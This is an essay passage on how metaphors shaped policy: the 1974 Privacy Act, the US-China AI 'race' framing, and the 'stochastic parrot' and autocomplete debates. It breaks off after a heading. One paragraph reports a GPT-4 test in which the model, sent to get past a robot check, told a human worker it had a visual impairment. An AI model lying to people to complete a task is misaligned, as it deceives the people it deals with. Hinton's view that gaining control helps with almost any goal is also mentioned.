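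Congress held hearings in June 1974 on a bill based largely on these principles. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) quotes the law professor Arthur Miller, who had been writing against the data centre since 1967. He warned of "a dictatorship of dossiers" that could be as repressive as a dictatorship with tanks. President Ford signed the Privacy Act on 31 December.

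The Act gives people the right to see and copy the records that a federal agency keeps on them. They can ask the agency to amend a record, and if it refuses they can add a statement of disagreement. Agencies may collect only information that is relevant and necessary to their work, and they generally need a person's consent before disclosing a record to anyone else. People can sue an agency that breaks the rules. *The Privacy Act of 1974*, a guide from the privacy campaign group EPIC, points to two large gaps: law enforcement agencies can exempt themselves from the rules, and agencies have used an exemption for "routine use" to share information without consent.

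These are remedies for a bad file. A file has a keeper, a subject and contents that may be wrong, so a legislator can easily see that the keeper needs duties and the subject needs rights. The "electronic brain" metaphor of the 1940s and 1950s had not suggested any such provisions. Congress was also regulating federal agencies, which was easier than regulating an industry.

In the opening findings of *The Privacy Act of 1974*, Congress found that computers had "greatly magnified the harm" to privacy, but the Act applies to paper records too. Its definitions follow the idea of a folder with a name on it. A "record" is information about a person that contains a name, number or other identifier, and the rights of access and correction apply only when an agency looks records up by that identifier. *Privacy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, describes a federal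 appeals court ruling that an agency must actually search this way, not merely be able to. If officials search a database only by date or type of case, the people named in it have no right under the Act to see their entries, even though a computer could find them in seconds. This limit suits a filing cabinet much better than a computer, though the drafters may simply have wanted a workable limit on what agencies had to search.

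### Orwell or Kafka

*Privacy and Power* (Solove, 2001) argues that Big Brother was the wrong metaphor for computer databases. Orwell's state watches people to make them obey, and they censor themselves for fear of being watched. The metaphor treats privacy as a kind of secrecy, which is invaded by spying on people or exposing what they hide. But most of the information in databases is dull, such as addresses, marital status and purchases. Computers process most of it without anyone reading it, and the companies that collect it usually want to sell things, not suppress dissent. Anyone who looks for the harms Orwell described will therefore conclude that most databases do little harm.

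Solove prefers Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Its hero, Joseph K., wakes to find officials in his room who tell him he is under arrest but do not know why. A court has assembled a dossier on him that he may not see, and it circulates among officials for reasons nobody explains. A painter who knows the court tells K. that the court never forgets anything. The court shows hardly any interest in controlling K. and ignores him for long periods. He suffers because other people make decisions about him from records he cannot read or answer. Solove thinks databases do the same to people who apply for loans, jobs or licences. For example, a record may describe an arrest at a peaceful protest in the 1960s only as "disorderly conduct", making it look the same as a vandal's arrest.

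Solove finds the older idea of privacy in the courts. In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), patients challenged a New York law that required records of everyone who obtained certain addictive medicines. The law distressed some people so much that they went without the drugs. The Supreme Court upheld it, reasoning that the state only had to avoid unreasonable disclosure and had taken adequate security measures. The patients objected to losing control of the information, whether or not anyone leaked it.

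Solove's criticism fits these judges better than the Privacy Act. The 1973 report had already said that when people give up some privacy for a benefit, both sides should take part in setting the terms. The Act also gave people the right to see and correct their files, which Joseph K. lacked, and Solove accepts that Congress sometimes treated privacy as more than secrecy. Even in 1966, people who used Orwell's vocabulary often had something closer to Kafka in mind. The writer Vance Packard told Gallagher's subcommittee that an American Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency".

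The Act's largest omission is the private sector. It binds federal agencies but not state or local governments, and marketers can build whatever databases they like. Business opposition is a more likely explanation for this omission than the misleading metaphor of Big Brother. That metaphor casts the government as the threat, and Flow notes that the hearings of 1966 and 1967 mostly did the same, but legislators also knew about private data banks. The Senate bill's original title covered state and local governments "and other organizations", and the privacy scholar Alan Westin urged Congress to give people access to most private files. The committee narrowed the bill to the federal executive branch and asked for a study of the rest. Solove himself says that lobbying by the credit industry had severely weakened the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which still let credit bureaus sell people's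 names, addresses and Social Security numbers.

*When the State Chooses Not to See* (Bassney and Clemens, 2023) adds that the defeat of the national data centre left a gap for others to fill. Solove has since become more doubtful about individual rights as a remedy. *Kafka in the Age of AI*, his essay with Woodrow Hartzog, argues that giving people more control over their data is not the way to protect privacy. The Privacy Act requires a good deal of citizens, who have to find out which agencies hold files on them, read the files and dispute any mistakes.

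### Credit files, army files and Watergate

The rights in the Privacy Act had a precedent in the 1970 credit law, which let consumers learn what was in their files and dispute it. Congress passed that law in response to complaints that credit bureaus ignored people's objections. Legislators could have extended the same idea to government files without being influenced by the phrase "Big Brother".

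Scandals also kept public attention on the subject. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former army intelligence officer, revealed that the army was keeping files on civilians' political activities. Ervin's subcommittee held hearings on government data banks in 1971, and the Senate Committee on Government Operations later employed Pyle as a consultant on the privacy bill. *Threats to Privacy Computer Data Banks Will Collect and Store Dossiers*, a newspaper article from May 1971, predicted that privacy would be the fashionable issue of that year, as pollution had been in 1970. It also reported that a British government committee was looking into the same problem.

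The Watergate scandal forced President Nixon to resign in August 1974. The Senate committee cited revelations about improper access to personal files among its reasons for the bill, but put them last in a list that included hearings on computers, insurance and credit reporting. Watergate is probably the best explanation of why Congress acted in 1974, but it explains the law's content poorly, because Ware's committee had started work in 1972, before the break-in became a national scandal. *Industry Leaders Testify at Government Privacy Hearings* (Hastings, 1976) also reports that studies in the United States, England and Canada agreed on access, correction and limits on reuse, and Watergate is very unlikely to have shaped the English and Canadian conclusions.

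Westin also gave the senators a financial reason to hurry, unrelated to Orwell or Nixon. Agencies were about to build large computer systems for welfare, health insurance and criminal records. If Congress waited, the agencies would later have to rewrite the software and reorganise the files at great expense.

"Data bank" and "dossier" were in wide use by August 1966, four years before the credit law and eight before the Privacy Act. It is harder to show that the words led to either law, partly because they were barely metaphors. Agencies did keep files on people, and the files did contain mistakes. The words may have had more effect on what Congress investigated. The social scientists had proposed a statistical service, and their critics responded by talking about dossiers. The Senate subcommittee then counted three billion records in existing files and published its findings in 1967 as *Government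 Dossier*.

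## The race with China, 2016 to 2026

"Race" is nearly as literal as "data bank". American and Chinese companies do compete to build the best AI systems, and both governments want their country to lead. The metaphor adds a finish line, a single winner and a shortage of time. It makes falling behind seem like the main danger, so a month of safety testing looks like a month given to the rival. It also draws attention away from accidents caused by haste and losses that both countries would share. "Arms race" presents the rival as a military enemy as well. A "Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, is a humiliation that sets off a national effort to catch up.

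*How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), by the legal scholar Claire Boine, argues that stories are "central drivers" of AI law and policy, and uses the race with China as its first case study. Boine's account of the race begins with the board game Go and ends with the $280 billion CHIPS and Science Act.

### From AlphaGo to the CHIPS Act

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. More than 200 million people watched. Go has about 10^170 possible board positions, far too many for the brute-force search that IBM's Deep Blue had used to win at chess in 1997, so AlphaGo learned by studying expert games and then playing against itself millions of times. Go has a special standing in China, where it was one of the four arts that ancient scholars had to master. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the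 world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The Chinese authorities banned live coverage and reportedly told some journalists not to mention Google.

Two months later China's State Council published a plan to match the world's leaders in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google China, called the AlphaGo victories China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, and suggested they had influenced the plan's timing and ambition. Boine thinks the comparison led Americans to project their own memories of the space programme onto China. In October 2018 Wired published "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", which cited Lee.

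According to Boine, the Cold War framing "soon became official U.S. policy" through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up under former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States depended on Taiwan for advanced chips and recommended heavy federal spending on American chip production. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 included $52 billion in subsidies for this purpose.

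The main evidence that the Go matches influenced China's plan is Kai-Fu Lee's account. A national blueprint with targets for three different years probably takes more than two months to draft, so Ke Jie's defeat two months before the plan can have had little effect on its content. Lee Sedol's defeat, sixteen months before the plan, could have had more. The censorship suggests that officials minded losing to Google in public. But many governments were publishing AI strategies at the time, as Boine acknowledges, and Canada had published the first in March 2017. Kai-Fu Lee also invested in Chinese technology companies and had reason to tell a story of national awakening. His book came out a year after the plan, so its Sputnik comparison could only influence how Americans interpreted it.

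### Race talk before AlphaGo

The phrase "AI arms race" was in use before AlphaGo's victories. In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers who wanted to prevent such a race used it in an open letter against autonomous weapons, asking "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". Geist (2016) was already advising researchers on how to help manage "the AI arms race". According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, after the letter the phrase became a catchphrase for both supporters and critics of military AI.

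*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It recorded 1,702 cases in which an article described AI as a competition. As a share of AI articles, this framing peaked in 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

The search was crude, however. It looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "battle", "rivalry" and "arms race", so it also caught companies competing with each other for customers. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, supplied 380 of the cases, more than any newspaper. The 2015 peak therefore shows that journalists and publicists already treated AI as a contest, but it does not show that they had China in mind. The frame was also never common. In 2020 it appeared in 1.3 per cent of AI articles, and more than 95 per cent used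 none of the four frames in the study.

Talk of a race between countries seems to have spread in 2017. *Mainframes*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, cites a Wired headline from 8 August that year about a "New Global Arms Race" among superpowers. It appeared a few weeks after China published its AI plan. Vladimir Putin also said in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Killer Apps* described this view as commonplace in capitals by 2019.

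Companies soon used the race to seek public money and argue against restrictions. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives several examples. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as competent as people at all tasks, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on work such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, compared how politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public talked about AI in Europe and the United States, and found that industry speakers used the race frame most consistently,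 while campaigners and academics never settled on a shared story.

### The commission, the chip shortage and the export controls

Congress created the commission in the annual defence authorisation act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. Lee's book appeared that September and the Wired article in October, so neither can explain why Congress created it. Earlier talk of a race might, since Congress acted a year after China's plan and the first headlines about a superpower arms race. The commission also grew out of routine advisory work at the Pentagon. According to AI Today (2025), Schmidt had chaired a Pentagon advisory board since 2016, urging the department to adopt commercial practices and modernise its software, before the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee called him about the new commission.

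The stories of 2018 could still have influenced what the commissioners wrote. Their final report retold the AlphaGo story much as Lee had, saying that the victory "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States. This is the best evidence for Boine's account, because an official body gave the story as a reason to act. Yet the commissioners also cautioned that the United States and China, unlike the Americans and Soviets in the space race, were not in parallel lanes. And Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that geopolitics was the dominant frame in only four of 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020.

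The link to the CHIPS Act is weaker. Congress authorised the chip subsidies on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission's final report but after it had published interim recommendations. Congress did not fund the subsidies until August 2022. By then a worldwide chip shortage, which Boine leaves out, had stopped production lines at car factories. The Commerce Department reported in January 2022 that the typical buyer's stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five.

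The shortage helps to explain why Congress found the money when it did, and why it set aside $2 billion for older types of chip that go into cars and weapons but are of little use for training large AI models. Companies that take the subsidies must also agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, which the shortage does not explain. That condition reflects rivalry with China, but Washington had reasons for it unrelated to Go or even to AI. Most of the world's advanced chips come from one Taiwanese company whose factories are about 110 miles from the Chinese mainland, and the commission worried about natural disasters there as well as hostile governments. Boine also links AlphaGo to a law authorising up to $2 billion a year in military grants for Taiwan, but the United States had been arming Taiwan for decades before AlphaGo.

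The export controls of October 2022 fit the race metaphor better than the CHIPS Act does. The month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer attributes this policy of containment partly to a belief that whichever country built AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. It credits the key work to several people, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. Three weeks before the controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. An official thus publicly gave the race as a reason for the policy shortly before the government adopted it, and a similar statement is harder to find for the CHIPS Act.

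Even so, the export controls probably did not depend on the metaphor. Washington had restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and officials who feared better Chinese weapons would have wanted the controls without any theory of AGI. By Transformer's own account, key members of the administration became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out, and by then the first controls were already in force.

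### Whether talk can start a race

In November 2017, two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that talk of an AI race carried its own risks. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they distinguished these from the risks of an actual race and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. They feared that racing would reward developers for cutting corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Talk of a race could start one, because a government that believes its rival is racing speeds up its own work, and the rival notices and speeds up too.

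China's 2017 plan never mentioned the United States, but Boine thinks Americans interpreted it as a challenge and responded with measures to contain China. The Wired article, for example, reported a leaked White House presentation that recommended building a 5G network with allies and without China. Boine argues that such signals probably made Beijing more determined to become self-reliant. Some of this determination came earlier, since China had set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014. The 2017 plan also implied competition, because leading the world in AI by 2030 meant overtaking whichever country was ahead.

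Scharre illustrates the danger of haste with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. During its development, the American military planned 103 tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect but carried out only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 the effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program manager blamed a funding deadline. No foreign competitor was involved, and Scharre worries that a perceived race would add to the pressure to cut corners. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) adds that a new military capability is most dangerous just after its introduction, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. Intense competition gives states a reason to deploy it before they have worked through that period.

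Many security analysts reply that the rivalry is real and that "race" merely describes it. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) treats the race as a fact of innovation policy. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) says the United States and China are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. On this view, China would act the same if Americans stopped saying "race". Jacobsen and Liebetrau also doubt that framing by politicians and journalists is the main problem. They link the risk of an AI arms race to a vision of technological superiority that has dominated American military thinking since the 1970s.

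Scharre accepts that the competition is real but denies that it is an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for abnormally fast growth in military spending, above 10 per cent a year on one definition, against a historical average of 4 to 5 per cent. In the 2020 fiscal year the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but even doubling so small a share would barely change total spending. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. HSToday's *China-U.S. Competition on A.I* describes an essay in which Justin Sherman takes a similar position and adds that the American and Chinese AI industries depend on each other and that "AI" covers many different technologies.

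There is good evidence that the United States and China compete over chips, models and military uses of AI, but much thinner evidence that China's government is racing towards AGI. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies do say they want AGI, though their companies have invested far less than American laboratories.

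Transformer is not a neutral source here. Its article is based on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and the magazine's main funder also funded CSET, which the article lists among the influences on Biden's policy. CSET's researchers warned in 2021 that cooperation on testing and safety could suffer if the media converged on the competition frame. This put CSET in an awkward position, since some of the people who worked on the export controls had previously been there.

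### One metaphor, opposite policies

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones. Williams writes that narratives of American leadership in AI collapsed. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", which again cast the United States as the country that had been surprised. The day R1 was released, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to do so, because the order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But the Republican platform had promised the revocation in 2024, so Sacks was using the race to justify a decision the party had already made.

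In July 2025 the administration published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, pressure against state AI laws and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. These measures follow from the race metaphor, but they also match what companies had asked for. In its comments on the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data, to the rivalry. On safety, the plan proposed research on how models work and how to test them.

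Officials have also used the metaphor to support opposite policies on chips. Biden's officials thought America would win by denying China advanced chips. Sacks argued that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed with Sacks, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls. CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits the controls with helping American firms to a seven-month lead, and estimates that the Trump administration's decision to loosen them could advance China's domestic computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. By November 2026 the administration was tightening controls again. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that the administration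 had just moved to limit several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

Since both sides wanted to win the race, the metaphor cannot explain why the government chose one chip policy over the other. It may have had more influence on what neither side proposed, such as joint safety rules that would slow both countries equally. A little direct evidence of this comes from China. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported by an American researcher who was there, but it describes the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises essays from Cambridge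 in 2026 that make a similar case. They argue that the frame is powerful because it becomes self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

The Pentagon has ranked the risks most plainly. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy in January 2026 declaring that the risks of moving too slowly now outweighed those of moving imperfectly. But the urgent language about a race had not secured the money to carry out the strategy.

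### Guardrails, but not second place

Trump used the race in much the same way through the autumn of 2026, though his openness to regulation varied. On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) quotes his answer that "whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged that some rules were needed but attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces". Before meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, later that month, he ruled out any move towards joint guardrails. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which he said was China's position too.

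He sounded more flexible in a television interview broadcast on 8 November. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), and he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. But he warned against rules that would leave the country in "a deep second position", and claimed that China had not restricted AI in this way. His party had lost both the House and the Senate in the election five days earlier, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), and that defeat explains his change of tone better than any new metaphor does.

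The race with China did limit which safety rules Trump would accept, so American rules depend on what Americans believe about China. Trump was wrong about Chinese regulation, because China has had binding rules for public chatbots and other generative AI services since 2023. A president who knew this could keep the race metaphor and still conclude that the United States had room to regulate.

On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI, which his administration now prefers to call "super intelligence", had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News organisations disagree about what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's headline uses "robust regulations". The wording matters because a president who opposes only globalist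 regulation could still sign an American safety law. Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

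## Stochastic parrots and autocomplete, 2021 to 2026

While Washington was coming to see AI development as a race to build something powerful, some researchers argued that the newest language models did not understand any of the text they produced. In March 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called such a model a "stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by probability, and a parrot can repeat words without knowing what they mean.

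### From predicting words to parroting them

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) responded to a rush towards ever larger models, as performance kept improving with size. In 2019, Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two years later, Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that language models have no access to meaning. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but the training text contains only the forms. A model can therefore learn which words tend to go together, but not what they are about. On this account, readers overlook this because they automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions behind any text, and so they supply the sense they find in the model's output. The model is only "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic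 forms" according to their probabilities.

In *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil (2023) retells a thought experiment that Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and starts answering in place of one of them. The trick works until the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what she can do with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot help. The story predicts a failure that anyone could observe, and that prediction became important once models improved.

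Most of the 2021 paper concerns practical risks. Text from the internet overrepresents some groups. For example, OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men. Cleaning the data can make the problem worse. The makers of one large dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly sexual, and so lost pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Datasets had also grown too large to document, so people harmed by their contents could not hold anyone accountable.

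The environmental warning relied on an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. The procedure included an automated search for the best model design, which required an unusual amount of computation. In April 2021 Google researchers calculated that the company's own search had emitted about 88 times less, so the figure was a poor guide to the emissions from normal training.

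The last group of risks arises when people mistake a model's text for the words of a person who is accountable for them. Extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a message board with imaginary supporters and make a recruit feel less alone. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation was fluent, so nothing in it suggested a mistake.

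Few of these warnings depend on the parrot metaphor. A model that understood language would still use electricity, and one trained on a biased sample might express the bias more skilfully. Bender and colleagues mainly wanted researchers to plan more carefully and to collect only as much data as they could document. They also raised the possibility of watermarking synthetic text so that it could be detected. Their only comment on law was to ask whether any policies could regulate these models effectively.

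### Google's part in spreading the phrase

The paper became famous three months before it was published. On 2 December 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced that the company had fired her over the paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives both sides. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told colleagues that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date, and Google cut off her email before she returned from holiday. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

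Google also told its researchers to take their names off the paper. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, signed it "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and lost her job in February 2021. In her lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits three collaborators not listed as authors on the paper.

Bender attributed the attention to Google. In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), she said that readers of the paper tended to wonder why anyone would fire Gebru over it. Tech Brew also reports that searches for "large language models" went "from zero to 100 (literally)" the week after Gebru's announcement. If those numbers come from Google's search index, 100 marks only the period's peak and could represent few searches. Even so, the dispute between Google and a well-known researcher made the paper news, and people who followed the dispute learned the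 metaphor from the title.

The phrase reached a wider public after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". His joke turned the metaphor around, because if people are parrots too, being one is no great limitation. Bender told Weil that people who say humans are parrots too want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they devalue themselves to match.

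Most Americans seem to have preferred other comparisons. AIhub's *Review of "Exploring metaphors of AI"* (2025) describes a study that collected more than 12,000 completions of "AI is like ___" in 2023 and 2024. The leading metaphors were tool, brain and thief. Favourites in 2023 included "computer" and "search engine", but a year later "assistant", "friend" and "teacher" had replaced them. The public was moving towards human-like comparisons while critics were urging people to avoid them.

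### Autocomplete and the blurry JPEG

Critics also called the models "glorified autocomplete" or "autocomplete on steroids", after the phone feature that suggests the next word. The comparison is easier to grasp than the parrot, and it accurately describes how developers first train a model. *Against LLM Reductionism* accepts that the comparison is partly true but objects to the word "just" in "just autocomplete", which suggests that models only memorise and cannot cope with anything unlike their training data. Neither claim follows from the training method.

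In February 2023, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a more detailed comparison in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), which begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. When the company copied a floor plan, three rooms measuring 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres were all labelled 14.13 on the copy. To save space, the machine stored similar-looking parts of an image only once, and it had treated the three labels as the same. This is "lossy" compression, which permanently discards information, as the JPEG format does with photographs. The wrong labels were perfectly legible, so people didn't get the warning that a smudged copy would have given them.

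Chiang asks readers to imagine storing the text of the web on a server with one per cent of the necessary space. They could keep statistical patterns but not exact wording, and a program could turn those patterns back into sentences. He argues that ChatGPT resembles this program and that its false answers resemble the wrong labels on the floor plan. The comparison explains why the errors are plausible and why they are unsurprising, since a program that has lost 99 per cent of the original must invent a good deal.

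*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, objected that a language model's compression differs from a JPEG's. The model's developers remove the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and the model adds randomness back to produce something like the original. On this view, a false answer need not be a degraded copy of a particular web page.

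Unusually, Chiang said when people should abandon his analogy. It would no longer apply if models produced text good enough to train new models on. Copying a JPEG repeatedly makes it worse, so he predicted that OpenAI would keep ChatGPT's output out of the training data for its next model. By January 2025 DeepSeek was training smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1, and the smaller models improved. Chiang's condition was at least partly met within two years, though developers still have to select such text carefully.

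### Dangers that seem serious and dangers that seem absurd

The "stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete" metaphors focus attention on what goes into a model and on who trusts its output. They make biased data, invented citations, leaked personal details and cheap, mass-produced propaganda look like serious problems, for which the natural remedies are to document the data, label the output and hold the company responsible. They also make the idea that a model could plan or lie seem absurd, because people don't think of autocomplete as having goals or intending to deceive.

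Bender applied this reasoning to Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, after it told the journalist Kevin Roose, who had asked about its dark side, that it could hack into any system on the internet. Bender told Weil that people could respond as if there were a malicious agent inside, which she called "the Terminator fantasy", or ask why a company had built a product that encouraged users to imagine one. The first response leads to tests of what the system can do, and the second leads to rules about how companies may design and present it.

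*Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI* takes the argument further, citing both Chiang and Bender in dismissing warnings of an existential threat as science fiction. But a machine can do harm without understanding anything. Wiener's 1960 warning about a war-planning machine, for example, did not depend on the machine understanding war.

In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a test in which researchers prompted the model to get past a website's check for robots. The model asked a human worker for help, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a visual impairment. The researchers had set up the task and carried out some of the steps, so the episode was not spontaneous. A linguist could fairly question whether GPT-4 meant to deceive anyone, but either way the worker received a false answer that served the model's task.

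In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence, but whose goals and limits are set by people. Someone who uses this term can worry about what the system will do next without attributing human intentions or moral responsibility to it.

### Hinton's reply

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped establish modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI. He accepted the word "autocomplete" but not the implication that such systems lack understanding. In a passage that Gelman (2023) quotes in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, Hinton argues that a system can become really good at predicting the next word only by understanding what people are saying, so training it to predict means "forcing it to understand".

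In *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024), Hinton explains how language models differ from old-fashioned autocomplete. The older systems count phrases and suggest "chips" after "fish and" because those words often occur together. A language model converts each word into a large set of features, lets the features of all the words affect one another, and uses the result to predict the features of the next word. Hinton built a tiny model on this principle in 1985, with about 1,000 adjustable weights and 100 training examples. He offered it as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and he thinks people understand language in much the same way as large models do.

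The statistician Andrew Gelman was unconvinced. He wrote that he answers many questions in research meetings by letting one topic remind him of another. These answers are often useful, he said, but careful reasoning feels different and takes deliberate effort. If people can say sensible things by association alone, sensible output does not prove understanding. A reader of Gelman's post added that Hinton had assumed there was no other way to predict well. Part of Hinton's conclusion also follows from his definition of "understanding" as the processing of features, which Bender would not accept.

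Chiang and Hinton disagree less than their best-known phrases suggest. Chiang points out that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. He therefore accepts that enough pressure to compress or predict can reward something like understanding, but he doubted that the models had got that far. GPT-3 almost always added two-digit numbers correctly but got only about ten per cent of sums right with five-digit numbers, apparently because it did not carry the one. This was a fair test in 2023, but a better model could pass it.

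In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of what one of its Claude models did internally as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model had already represented a possible rhyme, "rabbit", and it then wrote a line that ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. The model was planning only a few words ahead, but "haphazardly stitching" describes this poorly.

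Defenders of the parrot metaphor can answer that their claim concerned meaning, not performance. Freire and colleagues draw this distinction when they write that human-like performance does not necessarily come from a human-like mind. The dispute then depends on what meaning is, which no exam result could settle. Bender thinks words get their meaning from things in the world and from people's intentions towards each other. The Stanford linguist Christopher Manning told Weil that this view is too narrow, and that the contexts in which a word appears are enough to give its meaning.

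This defence works for the definition of a stochastic parrot, but less well for some of the arguments made alongside it. The 2021 paper also attributed models' success on language tests to shortcuts in the tests, and the octopus failed to give useful advice on fending off a bear with sticks, which any current chatbot can do. Bender could reply that the octopus overheard only two people, while a chatbot has read thousands of pages about bears, and that many newer models have also learned from images. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that bad advice was never a reliable sign that a system didn't understand meaning.

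Hinton ties the danger of AI systems to their understanding. In CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, he says that "because they understand, we need to think hard about what's going to happen next". A caption in Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023) quotes a different argument from him, that gaining control is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal. This second argument assumes that a system can pursue goals and recognise useful steps, but not that it grasps meaning in Bender's sense.

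### Looking for the parrot in official texts

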